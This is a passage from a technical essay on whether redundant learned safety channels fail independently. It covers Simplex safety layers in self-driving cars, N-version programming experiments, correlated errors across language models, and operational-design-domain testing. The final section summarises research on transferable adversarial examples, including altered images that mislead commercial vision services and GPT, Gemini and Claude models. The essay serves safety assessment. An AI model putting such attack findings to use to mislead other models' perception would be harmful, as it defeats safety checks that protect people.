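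The safety layer can also give the learned system the positions of obstacles so that it can plan a new path before the brakes engage. Bansal and colleagues tested this in another simulator, nuPlan, with an obstacle in the car's lane. The car avoided a full stop and finished the route in 29 of 39 runs.

Using the lane boundaries makes the checker partly dependent on the system it checks. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if the safety layer uses only outputs independent of obstacle detection. They call two functions independent if neither passes information to the other, directly or through other functions. Lane detection and obstacle detection meet this definition even though both read the same sensors. In the CARLA test, both come from a single model, TransFuser++, trained to do the whole driving task. Heavy rain or an unfamiliar road could therefore cause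 errors in both at once, and the definition doesn't rule this out.

Their own formulas show what happens when both fail. Suppose a lane error alone leads to unsafe behaviour with probability 0.2, a missed obstacle does so with probability 0.9 if nothing stops it, and a lane error misleads the safety layer with probability 0.5. If the learned system gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the probability of unsafe behaviour is:

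| Design | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned system alone | 0.2 + 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 | 92% |
| Perception Simplex | 0.2 | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.5 | 56% |

Bansal and colleagues acknowledge the increase and describe it as a small loss of robustness in exchange for better performance. Whether the loss is small depends on how often lane errors and missed obstacles coincide, which they didn't measure. They exclude such cases from the guarantee of both designs and assume that lane detection is correct in the scenarios they test.

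They also assume that no sensor fails, which leaves out an obvious common cause of failure. If the LiDAR stops working, the safety layer cannot detect obstacles and the learned system, which also uses camera images, loses one of its inputs. They further assume that the LiDAR algorithm works within its verified limits and that all obstacles stand still. The guarantee also holds for obstacles moving away from the car, such as traffic ahead on a motorway, but not for a pedestrian who steps off the kerb into the car's path. All the CARLA tests took place in daylight and clear weather, without other traffic.

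### Is the simple channel too weak?

Engineers use neural networks for perception because simpler methods did not work well enough, so it is doubtful that a simple channel can be a useful backup. A simple channel that detected pedestrians as well as the network would make the network unnecessary, and one that detects them less well may add little. Bansal and colleagues accept part of this argument and call the limited performance of safety monitors a major bottleneck.

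But the simple channel only has to detect danger, not do the whole task. The LiDAR algorithm cannot tell a pedestrian from a dustbin, but the car should avoid hitting either. The algorithm can also be much worse than the network and still be a better second channel than another network. Suppose the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000. A second network that repeats 60% of those misses would leave 600 joint misses per million pedestrians. A LiDAR detector that misses 5% of all pedestrians, and 10% of those the network misses, would leave 100. That is one-sixth as many joint misses, even though the detector alone misses fifty times as many pedestrians as the network. As with altered inputs, an assessor needs to know what share of the network's misses the other channel catches.

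The reply seems convincing when danger has a simple physical sign, stopping is safe, and false alarms are rare enough to tolerate. The last condition is hard to meet. Either channel can apply the brakes, so every false alarm from the simple one becomes a stop. Perception Simplex stopped in nine of ten runs for an obstacle that was not in the way. Drivers may switch off a system like that, and sudden braking on a motorway can cause a rear-end collision. Designers therefore have a reason to give the checker more information, as Bansal and colleagues did, but this can bring back some of the shared causes that the simple channel was supposed to remove.

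For other tasks, detecting the danger is as hard as the task itself. To notice that a car is about to run a red light, a checker has to tell red from green and know which lane the light controls. A verified LiDAR algorithm cannot do this, because it detects the shape of the light but not its colour. The designer would need another source of information, such as a radio signal from the traffic light, or would have to accept a second learned channel and measure how many errors it shares with the first.

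## Do independent design teams produce models that fail independently?

A company that needs a second learned channel can buy it from another developer. This earns the BETAPLUS points for using separate people who do not communicate. The points are based on the assumption that different people make different mistakes. If one programmer misreads a requirement and another forgets a boundary case, for example, their programs should seldom fail on the same input. N-version programming, which runs several separately written programs and votes on their outputs, relies on the same assumption. Airbus and the Swedish railways put two-program versions of it into service before anybody tested the assumption statistically.

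### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine, each write the same program from the same specification. The program read simulated radar points, checked fifteen conditions (for example, whether the points fit inside a circle of a given radius) and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the work with each other but let them consult any textbook, because two companies might also use the same one.

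Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Every program got a different set, because a shared set would have filtered out common faults. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared 241 output values per input with those of a reference program. A program failed on an input if any value differed.

Individually the programs were good. Six never failed, the worst failed 9,656 times, and the average was about 700 failures per million inputs. If the programs fail independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the chance that none fails on a given input is

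P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

and the chance that exactly one fails is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)]

The probability that two or more programs fail on the same input is 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that none and exactly one fail. If the programs failed independently at their measured rates, this would happen on about 127 inputs in a million, according to the blog post *Reliability via N-version programming?* (Shape of Code, 2026). Knight and Leveson counted 1,255. The standard deviation under independence is about 11, so the excess is about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their 99% confidence level. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

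A beta factor can also be calculated from their tables. Averaged over all 351 possible pairs, two programs failed together on about 13 inputs per million, compared with 0.36 if their failures were independent. Dividing 13 by the average of 702 failures per million for a single program gives a β of about 1.8%, which is respectable by the standards of Annex D. A pair in which either program alone can keep the system safe would fail about 54 times less often than a single program.

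Pairs of programs differed greatly, which the average does not show. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all 323. Another Virginia program failed 71 times, each time together with the same Irvine program. The Virginia and Irvine programmers worked some 3,000 miles apart.

### The critics and the reply

Avizienis and his former students Kelly, Lyu and Joseph led the criticism of the Knight and Leveson experiment. Avizienis had called the benefit of separate programming efforts the "fundamental conjecture" of N-version programming. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

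One objection was that the students wrote the programs casually and tested them little, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that the 200 tests were only an entry check, run after the students had done their own testing. The programs also failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates, although Knight and Leveson accept that one of those experiments may have used unusually hard inputs.

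The critics also had a contrary result from a later UCLA study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. But different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson saw coincident failures from faults in apparently unrelated parts of their programs, and they found no test of independence in the UCLA papers.

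The objection about size does not seem strong. The UCLA specification was 64 pages long and Knight and Leveson's was six, which supposedly left the UCLA teams more room for diversity. But Knight and Leveson point out that the UCLA specification was long because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. Both programs were also small by industrial standards.

The complaint that the experiment used students is fairer, though it also applies to the UCLA work. The experiment's only relevant evidence is that the failures of one Irvine participant with more than ten years of professional experience coincided with those of a Virginia student who had none.

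In *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led group that included Kelly then tested independence on twenty programs from four universities and also rejected it. The narrow conclusion that separately written programs do not automatically fail independently has therefore held up. How much the failures of professional teams' programs overlap is less certain. For the most critical systems, Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no feasible test could justify assuming independence at the failure rates required.

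### Why separate people make the same mistake

The usual explanation, expressed by the difficulty function, is that some parts of a problem are hard for everybody. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had given them the most trouble. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but rounding can make them disagree in borderline cases. Several checked whether three points lie on a line by testing for an angle of zero but forgot to test for 180 degrees.

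Knight and Leveson considered two other explanations. Compilers and tests may catch one-off slips more easily than misconceptions, so the faults that remain are the shared ones. The specification could also have been misleading, but they thought this unlikely because an earlier experiment had exposed its ambiguities.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. Five coding agents running 23 language models wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 never failed in a million inputs. The others produced 429 coincident failures, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

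Most of the failing programs made the same mistake. To find the smallest circle that contains three points, they computed the circle that passes through all three. When the points form an obtuse triangle, that circle is larger than necessary. Agents from different vendors made this mistake, in all three languages. Among pairs in which both programs sometimes failed, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs in 65% of pairs from the same agent and 55% of pairs from different agents.

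Voting among three programs still helped, reducing the average from 387 failures per million to 131, a threefold gain compared with roughly seventeenfold for the students' programs. One very poor program accounted for more than half of individual failures, and the other two programs in a trio could usually outvote it. Voting helped the rest much less, because any trio in which two programs shared the circle mistake failed on up to 419 inputs.

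### What two teams share when they train a model

Programming teams that don't communicate with each other still share a specification and perhaps a textbook, but each team has to work out the code itself. Teams developing learned components leave that work to training, so a shared resource affects the result more directly.

If two companies train pedestrian detectors on the same public driving images, their training data will have the same gaps, such as too few wheelchair users. If both follow a labelling convention that classes a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist, neither detector will learn to report that person as a pedestrian. Both companies may start from the same weights, pretrained by another organisation on general photographs, and so inherit the same errors. If both tune their detectors against the same benchmark, neither company will notice weaknesses that the benchmark does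 not test.

Neural networks can come to share errors without any communication between the teams that build them, so keeping the teams separate is weaker evidence of independent failure for two networks than for two hand-written programs. The measured overlaps are consistent with this. The networks that Gottschalk and colleagues trained on different data shared at least 60% of their errors, compared with an average of 1.8% for the student programs. The comparison is rough because the networks were wrong far more often than the programs and performed a different kind of task, so training is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

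*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, from the TIGARS project on self-driving vehicles by the safety consultancy Adelard and universities in Britain and Japan, cites Knight and Leveson's data, among others, for the claim that a diverse pair is on average ten to a hundred times more reliable than one program. For learned components, it recommends using different development platforms, network architectures and training sets, and estimating failure correlation from experiments where possible. Its advice about people is that the team testing a model should be independent of the team developing it, which is a different separation from the one BETAPLUS rewards.

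The project's own experiments were small. In one, a model car used one network to decide whether it was on a straight or a corner, then steered with one of two specialised networks. This worked significantly better than a single network in offline tests, although the first network sometimes chose the wrong specialist. Another experiment is more relevant to separate teams. The researchers trained a network to recognise attacks in records of network traffic, then retrained it on twice as much data. Accuracy on 170,603 test records rose from 97.7% to 99%, but the retrained network misclassified 784 records that it had classified correctly before. At 99% accuracy it made about 1,700 errors in all, so nearly half were new.

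An update can improve a detector's average score but stop it from catching cases that the other supplier's detector misses. Independent teams will update on their own schedules, and neither can see how an update affects the pair.

### Models from different companies

The largest direct comparison of developers, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025), measured how often two models that are both wrong give the same wrong answer. It used two public leaderboards, Hugging Face (349 models, 12,032 questions) and Helm (71 models, 14,042 questions). In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 jobs, and the study measured how strongly the models' differences from human ratings correlated with one another.

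For two models of average accuracy with different architectures, a shared developer raised agreement in the regression by about seven percentage points on Hugging Face and two on Helm. On the résumés, the effect was too small to distinguish clearly from zero.

High accuracy can increase shared errors more than a common developer does. On Helm, two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often, six times the effect of a shared developer. On Hugging Face, the two effects are similar in size. A careful buyer who picks the two best models from different companies may therefore get more shared errors than one who picks two ordinary models from the same company.

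Models from different companies can also have an undisclosed connection. A Google model and one from the firm Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the Helm questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

Work from 2026, using other tasks and measures, mostly agrees that models from different developers make similar errors. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested fifteen models on estimating rough quantities. Errors were not distinguishably more correlated within model families than between them, and they overlapped so much that thirty estimates from different models carried as much information as 1.65 independent ones. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Google Gemma model and a large Qwen model from Alibaba had more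 similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes, though that test was small. In *BioEVAL* (2026), a bioengineering benchmark, the strongest reasoning models came from several companies but succeeded and failed on similar questions.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* found that errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82 between the three language models it tested. Human forecasters' errors typically correlate at 0.1 to 0.3, according to earlier work the paper cites.

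Using a different model does help compared with retraining the same one. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between two AI judges that differed only in their training seed, and 0.24 on average between different models. The gain from a different source varies with the measure:

| Measure of overlap | Same source | Different source |
|---|---|---|
| Same wrong answer when both err, Hugging Face (chance: 13%) | 46% | 40% |
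| Same wrong answer when both err, Helm (chance: 33%) | 62% | 60% |
| Correlation of résumé rating errors | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Pairs of agent-written programs that fail on exactly the same inputs | 65% | 55% |
| Correlation of AI judges' errors | 0.36–0.39 | 0.24 |

"Source" means the company in the first three rows, the coding agent in the fourth and the base model in the last. All five rows cover language models or programs written by them, so the figures for pedestrian detectors could differ.

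### What a question about teams should ask

Separate people who did not communicate wrote the two programs in each of the 351 pairs of student programs, yet the overlap between the two programs' failures ranged from none to total. Knowing that two programs were written this way therefore gives very little information about how much their failures overlap.

A more informative question would be which datasets, labelling instructions, pretrained weights and test sets both teams used, including those from suppliers. A long list of shared items is good evidence of dependence, but a short one is weaker evidence of independence, because a supplier may not know or disclose where its model came from, as the Google and Writer models suggest.

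The second question, as with altered inputs, is how many of one channel's errors the other repeats. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) distinguishes how differently two programs are written from whether they fail on the same inputs, and a checklist should give credit only for evidence that they fail on different inputs. If detector B misses ten of 100 pedestrians that detector A has missed, β is about 10%, with a margin of error from roughly 5% to 18%. The images should come from a source that neither team used for training or tuning, and an assessor would have to repeat the test whenever either team retrains its model.

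When no suitable labelled data exist, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a partial substitute in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models 100 open-ended questions and used file compression to estimate how much structure each pair's answers shared, since similar texts take less space when compressed together. They corrected for letter frequencies, which also affect compression. On a scale where 0 is chance, agreement on wrong answers in ten unrelated benchmarks averaged 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the least similar. The correlation is weak, and even the least similar pairs agreed on wrong answers more than chance would predict, so the method can help a buyer choose between candidates but cannot supply a beta factor.

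If the developers can provide neither an inventory nor a measurement, it would be prudent to score the two channels as if one team had built both. This is slightly harsh, because using a different source usually reduces the overlap, but in most of these comparisons the reduction is small.

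## Is qualifying an operational design domain equivalent to environmental qualification?

Environmental testing earns more points than any other answer in Annex D. In IEC's 1997 draft, whose separation scores match the published ones, a system gets 20 points if engineers have tested it against all relevant influences, such as heat, vibration, humidity and electromagnetic interference. Separate boards, cabinets and cables together earn 10, and pairing an electronic channel with a relay earns 7.

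Developers of learned components follow a procedure that looks similar to environmental qualification. They list the conditions in which a detector should work, called its operational design domain (ODD), and test it across them. If the two procedures are equivalent, two detectors that pass for the same domain deserve the same large credit as environmentally qualified hardware.

### How engineers qualify equipment

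An engineer lists the stresses the equipment will meet and gives each a range, for example −25 to 70 °C for a control box. A laboratory checks that the box works at both ends of the range, and often somewhat beyond them. The owner may then install it only where conditions stay within the range. Annex D has a separate question on this last rule, worth 4 points, and gives 2 more points to designs whose components are rated generously, for example at twice what they need.

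Testing beyond the limit makes sense for heat because damage usually increases with temperature. A box that works at 85 °C will almost certainly work at 70 °C. Stronger vibration doesn't always do more damage, since a bracket can resonate and shake loose at one frequency but survive stronger shaking at others. Engineers therefore sweep through all the frequencies, which is feasible because frequency is a single quantity.

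The credit for environmental testing can change the beta factor. One of IEC's worked examples, a redundant logic system with little diversity and poor self-tests, scores 44.5 points with half marks for this testing. Full marks would raise the score to 54.5 and give a β of 2%, while no marks would lower it to 34.5 and give a β of 5%.

Half of the 20 points also count for more if the channels test themselves often, because a self-test may catch the first channel's failure before the second channel fails. With the best self-tests, the 20 points become 40 in the calculation of β_D. Self-tests do not help in this way when two detectors share a camera and the image is foggy, because the image reaches both detectors at once and causes no fault that a self-test could find.

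### How developers describe a domain

ISO 34503, the standard for describing an automated vehicle's operational design domain, groups operating conditions into three categories. Scenery covers fixed things such as roads and junctions, environmental conditions cover weather and light, and dynamic elements cover traffic and the vehicle's own movement. The developer states which values of each attribute the system must handle. The stresses applied in an environmental test correspond roughly to the environmental conditions category alone.

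*Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for BSI, the British standards body, applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles, to a network that finds road signs in camera images. Hawkins defines the input space in two parts. The semantic part is the domain, described using the structure of ISO 34503, and the syntactic part is the form of the data, such as image size and resolution.

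The main safety requirement is that the network correctly detects stop signs on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres. Other requirements limit false detections and position errors. Hawkins turns these into a minimum score of 0.90 for mean average precision, a measure that combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes. The network has to reach this score over a simplified list of conditions:

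| Feature | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Part of the sign hidden | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage to the sign | None, minor, severe |

A car at 50 km/h takes almost six seconds to cover the 80 metres. At ten frames per second, the camera records about 58 images of the sign, and the 95% requirement allows the network to miss two of them. A network that misses two frames of every sign meets the requirement, and those misses are harmless. A network that completely misses one sign in twenty, for example every sign behind a certain kind of foliage, also meets the requirement but could send the car across a junction without stopping. Hawkins also starts from a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, which would distinguish the two networks, but the frame requirement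 alone does not.

### How a test set covers the domain

Hawkins requires data for every viable combination of the listed features. The six features have 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some of them cannot occur on a road. The dataset has about 52,000 images of 43 classes of sign, an average of about 1,200 per class. Even if every image in an average class showed a different combination, the class would not cover all 1,728.

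The images also come from Germany, while the car will drive in Britain, so the developers remove signs that British roads do not have. They find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones, using simple mathematical models for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. People who took no part in development create a separate set for final verification, with extra images at the extremes and combinations that human drivers find hard, such as fog with a partly hidden sign in low light.

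If a detector finds all 59 independent signs in a test, this shows with 95% confidence that it misses no more than 5% of signs. Repeating the test for all 1,728 combinations, as a full argument might require, would take about 102,000 signs.

### Noticing that the car has left the domain

Some limits of a domain are easy to monitor. A map gives the type of road, and simple instruments measure rain, light and temperature. In Hawkins's example, the software that prepares images can reject any that are too dark, too noisy or from a damaged camera, and a rejection can put the car into a safe state.

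Other limits have no instrument to measure them. The car must already have found a stop sign to notice that foliage hides more than half of it. The fog limit is similarly difficult. Hawkins reports that the chosen network keeps its score of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5, but that level is a setting of the method that adds haze to test images. Somebody would have to translate it into a quantity that the car can measure on the road.

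A second learned component could detect such conditions from the image, but it would make mistakes of its own. In *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025) used CLIP, a general model that matches images with text, to label pedestrians by attributes such as age and clothing. They estimate that, in two sets of street images, CLIP labelled only 23% and 30% of the brightly dressed people as brightly dressed.

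Another kind of monitor rejects detections when the network's uncertainty is high. Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether such a monitor keeps working when conditions change. Their detector is a group of separately trained networks that find cars in LiDAR data. It rejects a detection if the networks' position estimates differ too much or their confidence is too low. They set the rejection threshold in one condition to keep wrong detections below a chosen share of accepted detections, then used it unchanged in another.

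When Patel and Jung counted each frame as an independent test, some thresholds failed when moved to greater distances, to rain, or between two separately trained detectors. The thresholds that still met the limit rejected most correct detections. But frames from one recording resemble each other, so they are not independent tests. When Patel and Jung counted whole recordings instead, neither of their two public datasets had enough recordings to show that any limit held, and no threshold demonstrably failed. The cautious reading is that a monitor needs testing in every condition where it will operate.

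### The argument for equal treatment

The two procedures have the same structure. Both set bounds on the conditions, test inside them and forbid use outside them, and both allow narrower bounds if the results are poor. For example, a manufacturer can lower a box's temperature rating, and Hawkins mentions restricting the car to a certain level of fog. The haze test resembles a climate chamber test, since the developers increase one stress until the network falls below its required score.

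Environmental stress is also an established cause of systematic failure. Part 2 of IEC (1999) has a table of measures against such failures, so environmental testing is already credited with addressing more than random wear. Keeping both channels out of harmful conditions removes a shared trigger, such as heat that stops two processors or fog that blinds two cameras.

The original credit has a physical argument behind it, that a pass at the limit implies a pass at everything milder. It also rests on engineering judgement, so a supporter of the analogy could add that giving 20 points to a tested domain would be no more arbitrary in that respect. Several recent experiments on detectors bear on whether the physical argument also holds for learned components.

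### Harsher conditions are not always harder

In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) measured how well five LiDAR detectors of different designs found cars in falling snow. They used two datasets and sorted the frames by how many laser points had hit snowflakes. On both datasets, detection improved as the snow got heavier.

Falling snow did make detection somewhat worse. When Yang and Bos filtered it out of the data with the heavier snow, the detectors' average precision rose by an average of 6.7%, but the upward trend remained, mainly because cars in heavy snow returned more laser points. Snow on a car makes the car slightly larger and scatters laser light in all directions, whereas smooth paint can reflect the light away from the sensor.

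An engineer who tested only in the heaviest snow would therefore have chosen the easiest frames in these datasets. The result covers only cars, and Yang and Bos do not yet know whether smaller objects such as pedestrians benefit too. They also cite an earlier study that found losses of up to 50% in heavy snow, but it merged data from different sensors, which could have distorted the comparison.

Detection can vary just as irregularly with size. *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026) reports that a network found small drones more reliably than either the tiniest or medium-sized ones. The medium-sized drones were probably harder to detect because they made up at most 1% of the labelled examples. For a learned component, a mild condition that is rare in the training data can be harder than a severe one that is common.

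### Do the listed conditions predict the failures?

A domain description is useful for a safety argument if its attributes separate the inputs a detector handles from those it does not. In the snow experiments, the amount of snowfall barely helped predict whether a detector would find a particular car. The number of laser points on the car mattered most in both datasets, and in one of them the car's distance mattered about as much.

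*EviScope* (2026) reports a similar pattern for radar, using nearly 775,000 labelled objects from truck journeys. A network that relies on a single radar frame cannot detect an object with no returns in that frame. For cars, the share of such objects differed by 57 percentage points between distances, whereas within any distance band the share differed by at most 10 points between types of weather or times of day. The detector's overall score ranged from 28 to 41 across the weather labels, but the rainy journeys followed different routes, so the weather may not be the cause.

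Grouping test results by attributes of the individual object can reveal more. Gannamaneni and colleagues searched for groups of pedestrians, defined by one or two attributes, on which a network did much worse than average. They first left out the smallest pedestrians, partly because size would have dominated the search. A detector tested on road images failed on about 6% of the remaining pedestrians, but on about 22% of a group that contained 14% of them. A second network, tested on city streets, failed on about 1.5% overall and 10.5% in its worst group. It would easily meet a 95% requirement on average but not in that group, which contained nearly one pedestrian in ten. For both networks, the weak groups were often defined by skin colour, clothing colour or whether the person was partly hidden.

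These failures occur within any reasonable domain, without specially constructed images. In another of their tests, a classifier recognised the person in 94% of some 200,000 portraits but failed on 69% of the women in hats, often because it labelled the picture as an object. Ambiguous labels in its training data explain some of these failures, but a developer would still be unlikely to list hats as a stress.

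The search can find only the attributes on its list. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that any method based on a domain description works less well if the description is incomplete, and that the test images may not cover the domain. The attributes can also occur together, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a failure.

Ordinary test scores are an even weaker guide. In Patel and Jung's rain test, a threshold chosen in clear weather no longer met its limit, although a standard measure of how well uncertainty separates right detections from wrong ones did not get worse. Two detectors with the same score in clear weather could therefore behave differently in rain. This would help a redundant pair if it made them fail on different objects, but all five detectors in the snow experiments depended on much the same properties of the cars, which suggests that the same objects are hard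 for detectors of different designs.

### What a pass is worth for two channels

Environmental qualification protects a pair of control boxes from failing together because a qualified box almost never fails from heat within its temperature range, so nobody has to know how the two boxes' heat failures overlap. A sign detector that passes a 95% requirement can still miss 5% of the frames inside its domain. A second detector that passes the same test may share all, some or none of those misses, so the test does not show how often both detectors fail together.

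Testing each condition separately removes part of this uncertainty. Write w_c for the share of images taken in condition c, and p_A(c) and p_B(c) for the two detectors' miss rates in that condition. Then

P(both miss) = Σ w_c × [p_A(c) × p_B(c) + Cov_c]

where Σ adds up all the conditions and Cov_c measures how far the misses coincide beyond chance within condition c. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of images contain fog and that each detector misses 23% of signs in fog and 3% otherwise. Each misses 5% overall and just passes. If the developers must also reach 95% in fog, they have to cut the miss rate there to 5%.

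| Test and overlap | Each detector misses | Both miss | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average only, misses independent within each condition | 5.0% | 0.61% | 12% |
| Each condition, misses independent within each condition | 3.2% | 0.11% | 3.3% |
| Each condition, both miss the same signs | 3.2% | 3.2% | 100% |

The stricter test benefits the pair by removing the dependence that fog caused. But it provides no information about Cov_c, which distinguishes the last two rows, so two separate certificates, however detailed, are compatible with almost any beta factor.

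The developers can estimate the missing quantity with little extra work by running both detectors on the same qualification images and comparing their results on each image. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses a related method, which records whether a camera detector and a LiDAR detector disagree about each object and relates the disagreement to the object's attributes. Objects that both detectors miss matter more for a safety case, and finding them requires labels from another source.

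Even this comparison covers only the conditions somebody listed. Hawkins's simplified list has no entry for snow, for example. If the developers of both channels used it to collect their training and test images, neither channel might have learned to read a snow-covered sign, and the joint test would contain too few such signs to reveal the problem. Two teams writing separate domain descriptions would probably still forget some of the same conditions. Records of missed signs from real driving are a better check, because nobody has to predict the condition.

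The 20 points should therefore apply only to the cameras, boards and cables tested in the climate chamber. Annex D is a method for hardware, and a draft revision from IEC (2025) still describes its common-cause methods as hardware methods. An exit monitor could reasonably receive a little common-cause credit for conditions it measures with an instrument, provided tests show it stops the car in time. If one monitor serves both channels, an assessor also has to count its failure as a common cause.

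Passing the domain test should count only as evidence of each channel's own failure rate. If two stop-sign detectors each meet the 95% requirement, the pair would get credit only for a miss rate of up to 5% of frames, the same as one detector alone, until a joint test supports a lower figure.

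## Are adversarial examples a common cause that the checklists miss?

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model get it wrong, usually by a change too small for a person to notice. Some also fool models that the attacker has never had access to, a property called transferability. A transferable example is therefore a common cause of failure for two channels that process the same scene.

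Fog, dark clothing and snow on a stop sign occur by chance, so an assessor can at least try to estimate how often they occur. An attacker makes an adversarial example deliberately and will prefer one that defeats both channels.

### The first measurements

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to a correctly classified image that would make an image classifier mislabel it, and found one for every image they tried. To test whether these changes fooled only one network, they split 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits into two halves, trained networks on each half, and tested each group on the images altered to fool the other.

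Images altered to fool one network always did so, but they fooled a network trained on the other half of the data only 5% to 8% of the time. Random noise of the same size caused errors on 2% to 3% of images, which is about the networks' normal error rate. When Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the changes, 22% to 50% of the images fooled a network trained on the other half, while enlarged random noise still caused errors on fewer than 3% of images.

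Three years later, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow, extended the comparison to other kinds of model, including decision trees, support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Attacks transferred between these too. The researchers also attacked classification services run by Amazon and Google without knowing which models they used. After the researchers had sent each service 800 queries, Amazon's misclassified 96% of the altered inputs and Google's misclassified 89%.

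### Transfer between current models

Researchers have since become much better at making attacks that transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of published methods under the same conditions. Each method altered 1,000 photographs using only a ResNet-50, a common convolutional network, and could change each pixel by at most 16 of 255 brightness levels. Wang and colleagues then tested other networks on the altered photographs. The table gives the share that each network misclassified, for an early method (I-FGSM) and a newer one (OPS).

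| Network that the attacker did not use | I-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 (convolutional) | 36.5% | 98.8% |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 17.7% | 98.7% |
| Swin (transformer) | 15.7% | 96.3% |
| ViT (transformer) | 7.5% | 90.6% |
| A network behind DiffPure, a filter that cleans images | 8.7% | 88.9% |

A vision transformer such as ViT processes an image as a set of patches, a very different design from a ResNet-50. That difference appears to protect ViT well against I-FGSM. Some of the 7.5% of images it mislabelled may be photographs it would mislabel anyway, since the count includes every wrong label. The difference gives very little protection against OPS. Both methods caused the ResNet-50 itself to mislabel images more than 99% of the time.

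Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, studied what happens when developers harden their models, usually by adversarial training, which mixes altered images into the training data. They prepared 36 network designs, each in an ordinary and a hardened version, and attacked some of them with images made on other networks, without querying the targets. The table gives the share of altered images that the targets still classified correctly.

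| Attack made on | Ordinary target | Hardened target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 33% | 48% |
| Hardened network | 27% | 13% |

Hardening helped against attacks from ordinary networks but made matters worse against attacks from other hardened networks. The hardened networks were also less accurate to begin with, classifying at most 72% of unaltered images correctly. The attacks changed brightness by up to 16 levels, whereas the training had prepared the networks for changes of only 2, so the results might be better with milder attacks.

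Results from other tasks vary widely. In medical imaging, *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) reports success rates of 91% to 93% for attacks transferred between different vision transformers, and uneven rates between convolutional networks. *MissClick* (2026) tested UGround and OS-Atlas, two models that find the right place to click on a screenshot. Attacks made on UGround misled OS-Atlas 39% to 55% of the time, while attacks made on OS-Atlas misled UGround 14% to 17% of the time. Fewer than 9% transferred in either direction when the attacker wanted one particular wrong click rather than any wrong click.

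Adversarial examples can also mislead large commercial models. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), altered pairs of pictures and captions, made using the small open model ALBEF, misled two small GPT-4.1 models about 69% of the time and two small GPT-5 models 33% and 47% of the time. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) includes examples in which GPT, Gemini and Claude models all describe an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't give an error rate, but they show models from three companies making the same mistake on one image.

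### Why one change fools two models

One explanation is that attacks transfer because different networks learn the same fragile patterns from data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict labels, including faint textures that a small change can reverse. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) argues that such patterns are real properties of the data, so networks trained on separate samples will learn many of the same ones. An attack that reverses a pattern to fool one network then works on any other network that relies on it. In support, the paper reports that attacks transferred more often to network designs that learned more from these patterns.

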